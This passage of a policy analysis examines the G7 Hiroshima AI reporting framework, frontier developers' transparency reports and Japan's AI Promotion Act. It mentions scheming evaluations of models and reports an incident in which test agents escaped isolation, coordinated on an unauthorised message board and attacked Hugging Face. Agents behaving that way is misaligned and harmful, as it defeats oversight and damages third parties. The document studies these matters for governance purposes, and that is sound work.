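Organisations that develop or use advanced AI can take part if they come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD) or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. The OECD defines "advanced" so widely that a company whose only AI is a spam filter would qualify. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the definition as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

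The eight questions on risk cover how an organisation defines "unreasonable" risks, how it decides that a system is ready to leave development, and how it works with others on systemic risks. But none of the 39 questions mentions weapons, offensive hacking or models that copy themselves. The drafters left out the code's list of seven risks, which was the code's main advance on earlier texts. They also did not ask whether a developer has a risk threshold or has ever held back a model.

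The imaginary company's model still helped six of forty untrained volunteers plan a dangerous procedure. Yet the company could truthfully write that outside experts test its models before release and that it acts on the results, and this answer would meet the form's requirements.

The OECD checks only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It does not assess the substance of the answers, which the organisation itself attests are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full, but a listing does not certify that the organisation complies with the code.

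The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. It can also ask for further information, including material it will not publish. But the OECD does not examine what companies write, so it would probably depend on a journalist, a rival or an employee to discover that a report was false.

### Nineteen, twenty-five and thirty-one reports

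Published counts of reporting organisations differ because they refer to different dates and rounds. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* counts 19 organisations in the first responses in April 2025. CAIDP counts 17 because it leaves out two very small organisations. Readers can reconcile the other counts using the OECD's dated list.

| Date | Reports | What changed |
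|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | First responses |
| End of May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital joined; the OECD analysed these 20 |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA joined |
| End of December 2025 | 25 | Infosys joined |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | First batch under version 2.0, a new round |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 | Four more under version 2.0 |

Of the 31 organisations in the new round, 16 were among the first 25 and 15 were new, assuming that an unnamed American entry is Google's.

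Japan's communications ministry counts seven Japanese companies in both April 2025 and October 2026, as 春夏冬 reported. Both figures are right, but the companies changed in between. Hitachi and ABEJA had joined by the end of 2025, bringing the number to nine. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had all pledged to return but did not do so in time for the October 2026 batch, which the health-technology company Ubie joined. In November an eighth Japanese company, Cognisant, reported under version 2.0.

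French organisations contributed to the growth in reporting. None reported in 2025, but nine did in the October 2026 batch, the year France chaired the G7. Host governments seem to be good at recruiting participants, as Japan had been before. Several of the French newcomers, including RATP and the legal-research company Jus Mundi, use AI or build services on it, so their participation widens the scheme but adds little evidence about frontier models.

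Pledges have not reliably led to reports. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it (OECD, 2026). Only about twenty of them had reports in the October batch.

### The frontier developers that report

Thirteen companies had committed to the scheme at its launch in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported by the end of April. Amazon reported at the end of October.

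Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again under version 2.0, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models, joined them. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had promised reports under the new version, but neither report was on the list by 19 November. The OECD expects a new report every twelve months, so Amazon's was overdue by then.

Meta and xAI have not reported in either round. Meta accepted both the White House and Seoul commitments, so its absence can't be due to a general objection to voluntary schemes. No Chinese developer has reported, and the eligibility rules appear to exclude companies based in China, which does not adhere to the OECD's recommendation.

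The scheme thus reaches most of the leading American developers, which is more than a Japanese ministry could have done alone. But these companies tend to publish a good deal about safety anyway, and the scheme often has nothing from developers that publish less.

### OpenAI's thirty pages

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the more informative reports from frontier developers on severe risks. OpenAI stated that it tests models before release for chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and for "model autonomy", meaning how far a model can act by itself. It then grades the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability or further develops one with "Critical" capability.

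These are risk thresholds, which the Hiroshima code lacks. But the report does not explain how much help with a weapon would make a model's capability "High", so readers have to look that up in the framework. The answer also omits the clause about less careful rivals that OpenAI added to the framework that same month.

The answers on outside testing are more specific than anything in the code. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch, with access to several versions over a period of months. METR, a non-profit, tested a later model, o1, for autonomy and the ability to do AI research, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its developers. OpenAI also cited its work with the American and British AI safety institutes.

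Loss of control comes up in two different senses. In its list of risks, OpenAI described "system oversight and control" as inadequate human involvement and unclear escalation paths. These are problems with how people organise their work, and a company could fix them with a better procedure. The tests for autonomy and scheming are much closer to what worried Japan's experts in 2016, but they appear only in the answers about evaluation.

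The question on systemic risks gave companies a chance to discuss chain reactions, the last entry on the code's list. OpenAI's answer covers child protection, election integrity, research on the effects of AI, and partnerships with governments. It does not mention the risk of a hospital or bank relying on one faulty model, partly because the question does not explain what "systemic" means.

Little of this was new. OpenAI's report links to the documents on GPT-4o and o1 where it had already described the tests, and it had published its Preparedness Framework separately. The answers on staff training and internal incident records have no such links, so outsiders may have learned something from them. Such reporting would matter more for companies with few public documents than for OpenAI.

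### Anthropic's ten pages

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost nothing about severe risks. In 33 of the 39 answers, Anthropic only refers the reader to other pages, mostly in the Transparency Hub section of its website. The report does not contain the words "biological", "autonomy" or "threshold". It is ten pages long, compared with fourteen for the report by Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, according to the appendix to the study by Bogen and colleagues.

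Those references were to detailed policies. In a text on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic described thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI autonomy, each of which requires stronger security and limits on deployment. The Hiroshima report did not repeat these details.

| Subject | OpenAI's report, April 2025 | Anthropic's report, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tests for chemical and biological risks before release | Only a reference to its website |
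| Cyber capability | Tests before release | Only a reference to its website |
| Loss of control | Tests for autonomy; outside tests for scheming | Only a reference to its website |
| Outside testing | Names METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes | Only a reference to its website |
| Risk thresholds | "High" and "Critical", without definitions | A reference to its Responsible Scaling Policy |
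| Incidents | Shares information with others when appropriate | An agreement with other frontier developers to share information on threats |

A company that keeps one current account of its policies and links to it, as Anthropic does, is less likely to contradict itself than one that copies them into several forms. But the linked pages can change. Anthropic has since revised its text, and its *Voluntary Commitments* now covers a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law. Readers who follow the 2025 report's links today will therefore find a later policy, and they cannot tell from the report what the company was promising when it filed.

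The two reports also give little evidence that the code changed anything. OpenAI's examples date from 2024, after the code, so it could have influenced them, but OpenAI does not credit it in its answers on risk. Anthropic lists both the code and the Seoul commitments as related to its thresholds. A company that had signed both could hardly say which of them, if either, led to a given test.

### The Japanese companies

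The nine Japanese reports of 2025 are between 10 and 18 pages long. Six came from telecommunications or information-technology companies: NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi. Bogen and colleagues found that companies of this type, in Japan and elsewhere, placed AI within their existing management of business risks, with ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, and stressed coordination between departments and compliance with national law. They considered these companies' reports thorough and methodical, but limited in their coverage of AI-specific problems such as the risks of frontier models.

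That is understandable where a company mainly installs other people's models for its customers. It can control who uses a system and what data goes in, but it may have no way to test whether the underlying model could help with weapons. The risk is that everyone in the supply chain assumes someone else has tested it. A Japanese bank could read its supplier's careful report, conclude that the supplier had assessed the model, and still know nothing about the model's most dangerous abilities.

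### What the studies of the first round found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers 20 organisations. The OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, through adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how models behave. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that larger developers had more advanced ways to assess risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often shared information through contracts with clients.

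The OECD relied only on the companies' own descriptions, so its findings cover what organisations say they do. Differences between the reports of large and small developers may well reflect better methods at the large ones, but large developers also have more people to write the reports.

The companies' answers were difficult to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that they varied widely, partly because of the unstructured form. He also saw in them an emphasis on European legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. If he is right, some of the practices in the Hiroshima reports may owe more to that legislation than to the G7.

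Bogen and her colleagues went further than the OECD by asking people who had not taken part. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people from companies and civil society and some who had helped design the scheme. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, so its results better reflect what interested outsiders think than what developers do. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

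The reports are hard to compare because organisations approached them differently. One analysis found that thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with material on specific models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. Eight answered primarily as developers and six as deployers. About a third relied heavily on links to outside pages.

The more serious problem is that companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The researchers also found that the developers under the most public scrutiny could have given the most detail, but sometimes gave less and relied on documents they had already written. Anthropic's report is a good example of this.

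Neither the OECD nor the Brookings team scored the companies against the code. A University of Tokyo team, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed eleven participants, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones. Participants objected when the team proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports.

In a ranking, a company with weak practices would do badly, and one with good practices might too if its report was short. But without some comparison, careful developers gain little from taking part. The Brookings study argues that a company with better safeguards than its rivals will struggle to get credit for them if readers can't tell the reports apart.

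### Reports by volunteers about themselves

Suppose ten companies build frontier models and only five test them properly for biological risks. If only those five choose to report, every report on the OECD's website will describe proper testing. Even if all the reports are honest, someone who read them all would get an excellent impression of the industry and be wrong about half of the companies.

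The companies also decide what to include. Without lying, a developer can describe a test that went well and leave out one that didn't, since the form doesn't require either. The OECD tells organisations not to include confidential information, which is sensible for the details of a dangerous capability but gives a company an easy reason to leave out an awkward result.

Participants told the Japanese ministry and the OECD that they had gained from taking part. Bogen and colleagues explain that filling in the form can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. These gains are worthwhile, especially for a smaller firm that has never written its policies down, but they fall far short of a new test for weapons capability or a delayed release.

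The argument that the reports will become useful later is stronger. Once a company has publicly described its safeguards, customers, regulators and courts can hold it to that description, and successive reports should show whether it has dropped a practice. This works only if the answers are specific, because a company could truthfully write "We take appropriate measures" in both 2025 and 2030 even if it had dropped a safeguard in between.

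Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend more numbers, examples of good reporting, and direct answers instead of bare links. They want organisations to identify which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what they found. For frontier risk, the audits matter most. They also suggest that reports cover how independent safety teams are from commercial pressure and who has authority to decide in high-risk situations. Companies would find it much harder to answer those questions with generalities.

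### Version 2.0

In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP. The new version, which the OECD had tested with organisations from seven countries, keeps the seven sections. It adds tick-boxes to the written answers and separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. In June 2026 Japan's communications ministry published a guide for newcomers that goes through the earlier answers question by question.

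The tick-boxes make the reports somewhat easier to compare, because readers can now count how many organisations claim a practice and then see how each describes it. But a tick is still only the organisation's own claim, and an organisation that tests for two days can tick the same box as one that tests for a month.

Companies that operate in Europe may find the form easier to complete than others do, because they can reuse evidence they have prepared for European regulators. The French safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 per cent of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of the whole form, align strongly or partly with the rules. Outsiders benefit because the Hiroshima answers are public,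 but for these companies the form will often summarise work that the law already requires.

The addition most relevant to loss of control covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations in the October batch, 26 build or use agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that extend beyond the model to its tools, data, memory and connected systems.

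That last figure is low given how much an agent's danger depends on what it can reach. A model that writes harmless code in a sealed environment might do real damage with a password and an internet connection. One very small company reported checking each AI tool for "what it could do without human action", so such checks don't require a large safety team. The OECD's figures count only what organisations chose to write, so they don't show how many assessed connected systems, or how well.

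*Inside AI risk management* announces a fuller analysis of the new round, which will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The case combined a cyberattack with a partial loss of control, two of the dangers the code lists.

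It also exposed a gap in the code's provisions on incidents. The provisions on monitoring and public reports apply to released models, whereas this incident happened during a test. Action 1 covers secure testing, and Action 4 would cover sharing what OpenAI learned about dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI could decide when to tell the authorities.

In its answers of April 2025, OpenAI had written that it tested unreleased models in environments with restricted access and security monitoring, and that for advanced agents it used "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". The break-in fifteen months later shows that readers can learn little from a general description about whether a safeguard will hold, though it does not prove that these statements were false when OpenAI made them. The answers would have been far more useful if they had included the number of times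 agents had got out of a test environment, or the result of an outsider's attempt to break the isolation.

OpenAI had written that it shared information about incidents through direct contact with those affected, public posts and legal disclosures "where required". After the break-in it notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under EU law, but that future incidents may not be.

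Notifying a regulator does not by itself inform the public. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, writes that the public learned of the recent incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators. The EU's rules did not require an independent investigation of the Hugging Face case. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited. GovAI thinks they produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. No source records a role for the Hiroshima reporting framework.

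## Japan's policy of promoting AI and its stance on severe risks

In May 2025, while Japan was recruiting companies to report under the Hiroshima code, its parliament passed a law to promote AI at home. Sanae Takaichi became prime minister that October, a few months after the law took effect, and put AI at the centre of her growth strategy. As a minister, she had presented the eight principles at Takamatsu. A government that wants everybody to use AI might well lose interest in limits on the most dangerous models. If that happened, we would expect Japan to have held a firm position on such limits before the law passed and to have asked less of other countries afterwards.

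### What the AI Promotion Act provides

Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which calls it an "innovation-first" law. The Act's text supports that description, since its stated purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research, development and use (English version on a government database, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Under Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industries more competitive. The article treats AI's importance for national security as a reason to build up Japan's own capacity and does not mention dangerous models.

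One paragraph of Article 3 covers the risk that using AI for the wrong purposes or in the wrong way could facilitate crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The government must therefore ensure transparency and take other necessary measures. "Crime" is broad enough to include a terrorist attack, but the act does not mention weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control or failures that spread between systems. Its definition of AI covers any technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, with no separate category for frontier AI.

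The government has a few ways to act on a risk:

- Under Article 13, it draws up guidelines that follow the purport of international norms.
- Under Article 16, it collects information on trends, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and gives companies guidance and advice.
- Under Article 25, the AI Strategy Headquarters, a body of all the cabinet ministers with the prime minister in the chair, may ask companies for cooperation.

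Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. This is the act's strongest wording on companies, but the act does not back it with fines, licensing requirements or a power to issue orders.

Suppose Japanese officials believe a new foreign model can plan an attack on a power grid. They could ask the developer for its test results, advise it to delay the release in Japan and warn the electricity companies. If the developer refused to help, they would have no further options under the act. They might find a power in another law, but it would probably be for punishing the attacker.

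Article 16 is also better suited to ordinary harms than to catastrophes. Officials can study cases of deepfake fraud and advise companies on how to prevent more, but studying past cases would start too late to prevent a catastrophe. The power to collect information on trends is more useful for catastrophic risks, since officials could use it to study a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it.

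The act is more ambitious on international policy. Japan is to "endeavor to play a leading role" in international cooperation on AI, and under Article 17 the government is to take an active part in making international norms. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* likewise puts international norms beside the aim of making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. Together, Articles 13 and 17 mean that Japan helps write international guidance and then reflects it in its domestic guidelines. The act therefore gave officials a legal reason to continue the Hiroshima work, but it also tied the domestic guidelines to weak texts. The Hiroshima code has no risk threshold, so guidelines that follow it faithfully need not have one either.

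### What the AI Safety Institute may do

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the government's centre for the technical evaluation of AI models. The act does not mention it. Its tasks come from government plans, most recently the AI Basic Plan as revised in July 2026. According to the final draft of the revised plan, the institute is to write guidelines on the safety and security of AI, including agents, evaluate highly capable models to help prevent threats to national security, and assess how good models are at cyber operations. It also collects and shares international information on AI vulnerabilities and incidents, and works on technical standards.

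The institute can thus test any model it can obtain, including any on public sale. It needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release or a version without its safeguards, because neither the act nor the plan gives it a right of access. It also cannot stop a release. Under the plan, the government will set up a way to feed evaluation results into rules, guidelines and the work of ministries, so the institute's influence depends on how other officials use its findings.

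The plan promises to strengthen the institute drastically by hiring technical experts and building evaluation facilities, but the section on governance gives no budget or staff numbers. The plan is more specific about industry, where it expects public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 to reach 23.1 trillion yen in AI for particular industries, 10.5 trillion in AI for robots and other machines, and 68 trillion in the semiconductors behind them. These sums are not a fair measure of priorities, since a testing institute costs far less than a chip factory.

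### Why low adoption led to promotion

The most developed explanation of Japan's choice is the 2026 review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, which KeAi Publishing summarised. They start by noting that Japan used AI much less than other rich countries did. Its population is ageing, many of its industrial computer systems are old, and the engineers who maintain them are close to retirement. Farms, nursing homes, building sites, shops and logistics companies are short of workers, so AI looks like a replacement for workers the country no longer has. Yokoyama says the urgency comes "from the economic and social cost of AI going unused", not from the risks of using it.

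Wang and Yokoyama attribute the reluctance to a lack of trust. Ignorance does not seem to be the cause, since Japanese respondents in the team's international surveys scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge, though they had the least confidence in their own understanding. The lack of trust may partly explain why "trustworthy AI" recurs in Japanese policy, where the phrase serves both safety and sales, because a hospital that trusts its software will use more of it.

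The review also explains why the government thought it could manage without penalties. Japanese agencies have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations. Companies care about compliance and reputation, and ministries work closely with organised business, so a voluntary guideline can have much the same effect as a binding rule. The headquarters under the prime minister is supposed to address the division of authority among ministries, which has hampered Japanese policy in other fields.

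After the act passed, personal use of generative AI rose sharply, and the share of companies trying it out approached international levels. But the gap in deployment between large and small companies did not narrow, and Japanese companies still rated their own progress in transforming their work near the bottom of the scale. Wang argues that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the capital, technicians or managerial authority needed to replace old systems. It is uncertain how much of the rise in use the act caused, because the models also improved a great deal over the same period.

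Wang and Yokoyama's warning about path dependence is the important part of their review for severe risks. They think a country that writes AI promotion into a statute may find it harder to regulate when circumstances call for it. This could happen in Japan because the headquarters exists to promote AI, ministers can point to rising use as success, and companies invest expecting light rules. An official who proposed a mandatory safety test would then have to argue against both the companies and the stated purpose of the law.

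The review finds some flexibility in the yearly revision of the AI Basic Plan, which survived a change of prime minister and does not require parliament to reopen the act. The government can use the plan to move money, staff and official attention towards frontier risk within months, but the plan can't oblige a developer to do anything. Under the act, the government must also review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. In November 2026 a government working group presented a draft with duties and penalties, which suggests that path dependence had not ruled out regulation altogether.

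### The AI Basic Plan before and after July 2026

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its subtitle promised Japan's revival through "trustworthy AI", and a Cabinet Office paper of April 2026 quotes the plan as calling for innovation and risk management to be combined even more thoroughly than before. The revised plan followed on 14 July 2026, as MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Besides wider use of AI, the government now wants every organisation to rethink its decisions and working methods on the assumption that AI is available.

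Both plans have the same four headings: using AI, developing it, leading its governance, and adapting society to it. The final draft of the December plan had about two pages on governance, and the July plan has about three. The whole plan grew from roughly fifteen pages to twenty-one, so governance takes up about the same share as before.

The language on danger was the more significant change. The July plan opens by describing how quickly AI agents had spread in the six months since December, and warns that risks had become more complex and more serious. It describes technical risks, such as large-scale outages caused by a chain of faults, and social risks, such as lost jobs and unclear responsibility. The main security risk it identifies is a cyberattack in which an agent finds a flaw, plans the attack, carries it out and corrects its own mistakes.

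The table sets the plan's measures against the four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | What the July 2026 plan contains | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | One item on AI-assisted crime and terrorism, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks | National Police Agency |
| Cyberattack | Warnings to infrastructure operators, checks of important government systems, work with foreign agencies and AI developers, tests of models by AISI | Cabinet Secretariat, with eleven other bodies |
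| Loss of control | No measure under that name; support for guardrails and for control functions in the design of models | Cabinet Office, mainly through AISI |
| Spreading failures | A warning about chains of faults, but no measure specifically against them | Nobody in particular |

The plan gives by far the most attention to cyberattacks. It refers to a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield, which the government will apply first to finance and a few other fields and then to more of the economy. Software companies are to use highly capable AI to find and repair flaws earlier, and the government will use it on its own systems too.

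The package includes cooperation with foreign agencies and developers because the most capable models are American, and Japanese defenders need access to them and early information about what they can do. This need has probably made the Japanese government more interested in frontier models than it was a year earlier. It also makes the government dependent on companies whose conduct it might later want to restrict.

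By comparison, the item on terrorism is brief and gives the task to the police, who can look for a person trying to make a pathogen but cannot change the information a model will provide to that person. The plan does not require developers to test for weapons capability, although AISI could choose to include such tests in its evaluations.

### Claude Mythos and the June draft

The government released a draft of the revision in June. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a report from the Emirati news agency WAM published by Japan Herald, relays an account of the draft from the Japanese agency Jiji Press. The draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos "in mind". It proposed working more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers to counter misuse, and supporting technology that detects AI-generated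 content.

All of these points are in the July text. The June draft has the same chapters and sections as the final version. Consultation is unlikely to have changed much, since it lasted less than a week. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that this was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the guidelines the government issued under the act in December.

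When the Cabinet adopted the revision, Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) again mentioned the launch of Mythos as part of the background. The article describes the government as working with foreign agencies and developers to strengthen AISI. The final draft lists strengthening AISI and foreign cooperation as separate items, and the cooperation is for cyber defence in general.

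The plan's opening chapter and governance section use the general term "high-performance AI" and do not mention Mythos, so the link to Mythos rests on Jiji's reporting. The link is plausible, because the plan says the cyber threat had already become real now that autonomous AI attacks could discover previously unknown flaws, a claim that would have been hard to make before a model could do this well.

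Mythos did not cause the revision, which Takaichi had ordered on 19 December 2025, before the Cabinet adopted the first plan. She asked for a fuller version by the summer, with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy. Her request, as quoted in the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper, does not mention cyberattacks. A working group discussed how to strengthen AISI three times between 18 February and 30 March. The revision thus began mainly as a plan for growth, and much of the urgency about cyberattacks came later, as the models improved.

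### Japan's statements abroad before and after the act

Japan's ambitions for governing AI were already modest before its 2025 act. According to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), Japan proposed its principles at Takamatsu as a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. The basic philosophy of the draft guidelines it prepared the next year for international discussion included avoiding an excessive burden on developers. In Tsuchiya's English summary of the draft, developers should "pay attention to" the controllability of AI systems, whereas under the 2016 handout they were to ensure it. The summary comes from a slide, so it is weak evidence for a change in the wording, but Japan plainly favored a light touch eight years before the act.

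Japan seemed about to change course once, in early 2024, when the government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The 2025 act retreated from that position. But the signals concerned domestic law, and in the same months Japan was promoting the Hiroshima code abroad as a voluntary text.

Japan continued the Hiroshima work after the act passed. In December 2025, a communications ministry report set out two priorities for the year: getting more companies to use the reporting framework and more countries to join the Friends Group. The group then had 59 members, and it kept growing in 2026. This recruitment suggests that the government was still interested in the work, though more members do not make the code stricter.

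Takaichi's statements on AI nearly always address both growth and safety. On 19 December 2025 she told the AI Strategy Headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" and that Japan should "launch a counteroffensive" in the field. At the same meeting she ordered officials to work towards an international AI summit in Japan, where governments and researchers would discuss risk and other subjects, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

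Takaichi's messages to foreign audiences in the following months were gentler and more generic. In February 2026 she told a summit in India that innovation needed "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" (*Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In a March message to the Friends Group, she recalled her proposal at Takamatsu and asked members to minimise the risks of AI, including those to information security. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June she called AI an engine of global growth and stressed the importance of addressing its risks appropriately (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"*, 2026).

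A joint statement with France in 2026 went a little further. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, the two countries stressed the need for deeper cooperation on safety and security risks from AI models and agreed to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima process. President Emmanuel Macron also supported Takaichi's plan for a summit.

Takaichi made the clearest statement on 9 November 2026, when she joined a French meeting on AI security by video. She said that cutting-edge AI posed new security challenges, such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control, and that these required international cooperation because they crossed borders, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She added that governments should discuss how to both encourage innovation and deal with risks, and repeated that Japan hoped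 to host a summit soon.

A Japanese prime minister was now speaking of loss of control by name, ten years after the Takamatsu proposal tried to establish what control would require. The setting may have contributed, since guests at a security meeting tend to use the host's vocabulary, and France had already put loss of control on the G7's agenda in October.

### Whether Japan signed the Paris Call

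The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyber and CBRN misuse and on loss of control. They also promise to publish test results in a standard format, unless the results are sensitive, and to share information on serious incidents. Developers commit to building emergency shutdowns for the models they operate, including those still in training and those used only by their own staff.

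Japan's experts had already discussed this provision, an emergency stop, in 2016, but the Hiroshima code left it out. The Paris Call's coverage of internal use also fills a gap in the code. But the Paris Call has no common risk threshold and no penalty. The French safety organisation CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Whether Japan signed is surprisingly hard to establish, because two signatory governments published different lists.

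| | Canada's list, 9 November | The Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten, including Japan's Sakana AI | Nine, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | Four signatories | None listed |

A report on a German-language news site about Japan is consistent with the Canadian list. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Takaichi called for better regulation of AI but did not sign the final document. Jiji's report of the meeting does not mention whether she signed.

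The later list deserves more weight. In its *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the office of the Prime Minister of Canada noted that the statement was still open to new endorsements and that an update was under way. Canada also seems to have posted an earlier version of the text. Its copy lacks the word "verification" in a sentence on urgent priorities, while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) both include it. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone most likely joined after Canada had drawn up its list, and Ziegler may have relied on the earlier names.

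That is not certain. The Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November. It lists Japan but not Sakana AI, while the Canadian page lists Sakana AI but not Japan, so the difference may be a clerical error. Neither government explains it or says why Japan might have stayed out or joined late.

If Japan signed the Paris Call, it accepted more abroad than its own law requires. Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. The AI Promotion Act contains no such standards for frontier models and no power to enforce them. If Japan did not sign, that would be some evidence of reluctance, but weak evidence without a stated reason. At present, the Paris Call is not good evidence that promoting AI at home made Japan unwilling to act abroad.

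### Displacement, parallel policies or more capable models

Japan's promotion policy could plausibly relate to its stance on severe risks in three ways. Promotion may have displaced safety. The two policies may have developed separately, with little effect on each other. Or AI models may have become so capable that Japan would have changed its language under any domestic policy.

Promoting AI does not appear to have displaced Japan's work on severe risks abroad. Japan kept up the Hiroshima work, and its prime minister was more explicit about loss of control eighteen months after the act than she had been earlier that year. The main evidence for displacement is the act itself. The government turned away from stronger regulation in 2024–25, passed a law that omits the gravest risks, and then talked of a counteroffensive. It also has a limited number of AI specialists, and those who draw up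 investment plans are not testing models. But Japan had favoured non-binding texts and light burdens since 2016, so the act can hardly have caused that preference. More likely, the preference produced both the diplomacy and the act.

Japan never proposed measures such as risk thresholds or a right for public institutes to test models before release. A defender of displacement could reply that speeches matter little and that the damage lies in these omissions. This is a reasonable complaint about Japanese policy, but it does not help explain a change in 2025, because Japan had not proposed thresholds before then either.

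The idea of parallel policies is close to the government's own view. One of the four principles in the July plan is to treat domestic and foreign policy as two sides of the same thing, and another is to combine innovation with managing risk. The act has clauses on both. Yet any government would describe its policy this way, and the description would fit a year of safety work as well as a year of subsidies. The idea describes Japan's actions fairly well but doesn't explain why the language became sharper in 2026.

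More capable models explain the timing better than the act does. The act did not change between June 2025 and November 2026, but officials became more specific about cyberattacks and then about loss of control. Over the same period, Anthropic launched Mythos, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No Japanese official has publicly tied Takaichi's remarks to that break-in, but their combination of cyberattack and loss of control closely matches it.

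This account also helps explain the uneven contents of the July plan. Twelve government bodies share the work on cyberattacks, which were visibly getting worse, while weapons get a single item and chains of faults get a warning. A plan based on the worst possible outcomes would probably have covered biological weapons at greater length. Japan seems to have responded to the danger that had just been in the news, much as its experts in 2016 wrote mostly about robots. Setting priorities this way is sensible for cyber defence, where defenders learn from each attack, but it is a poor way to prepare for an event that might happen only once.

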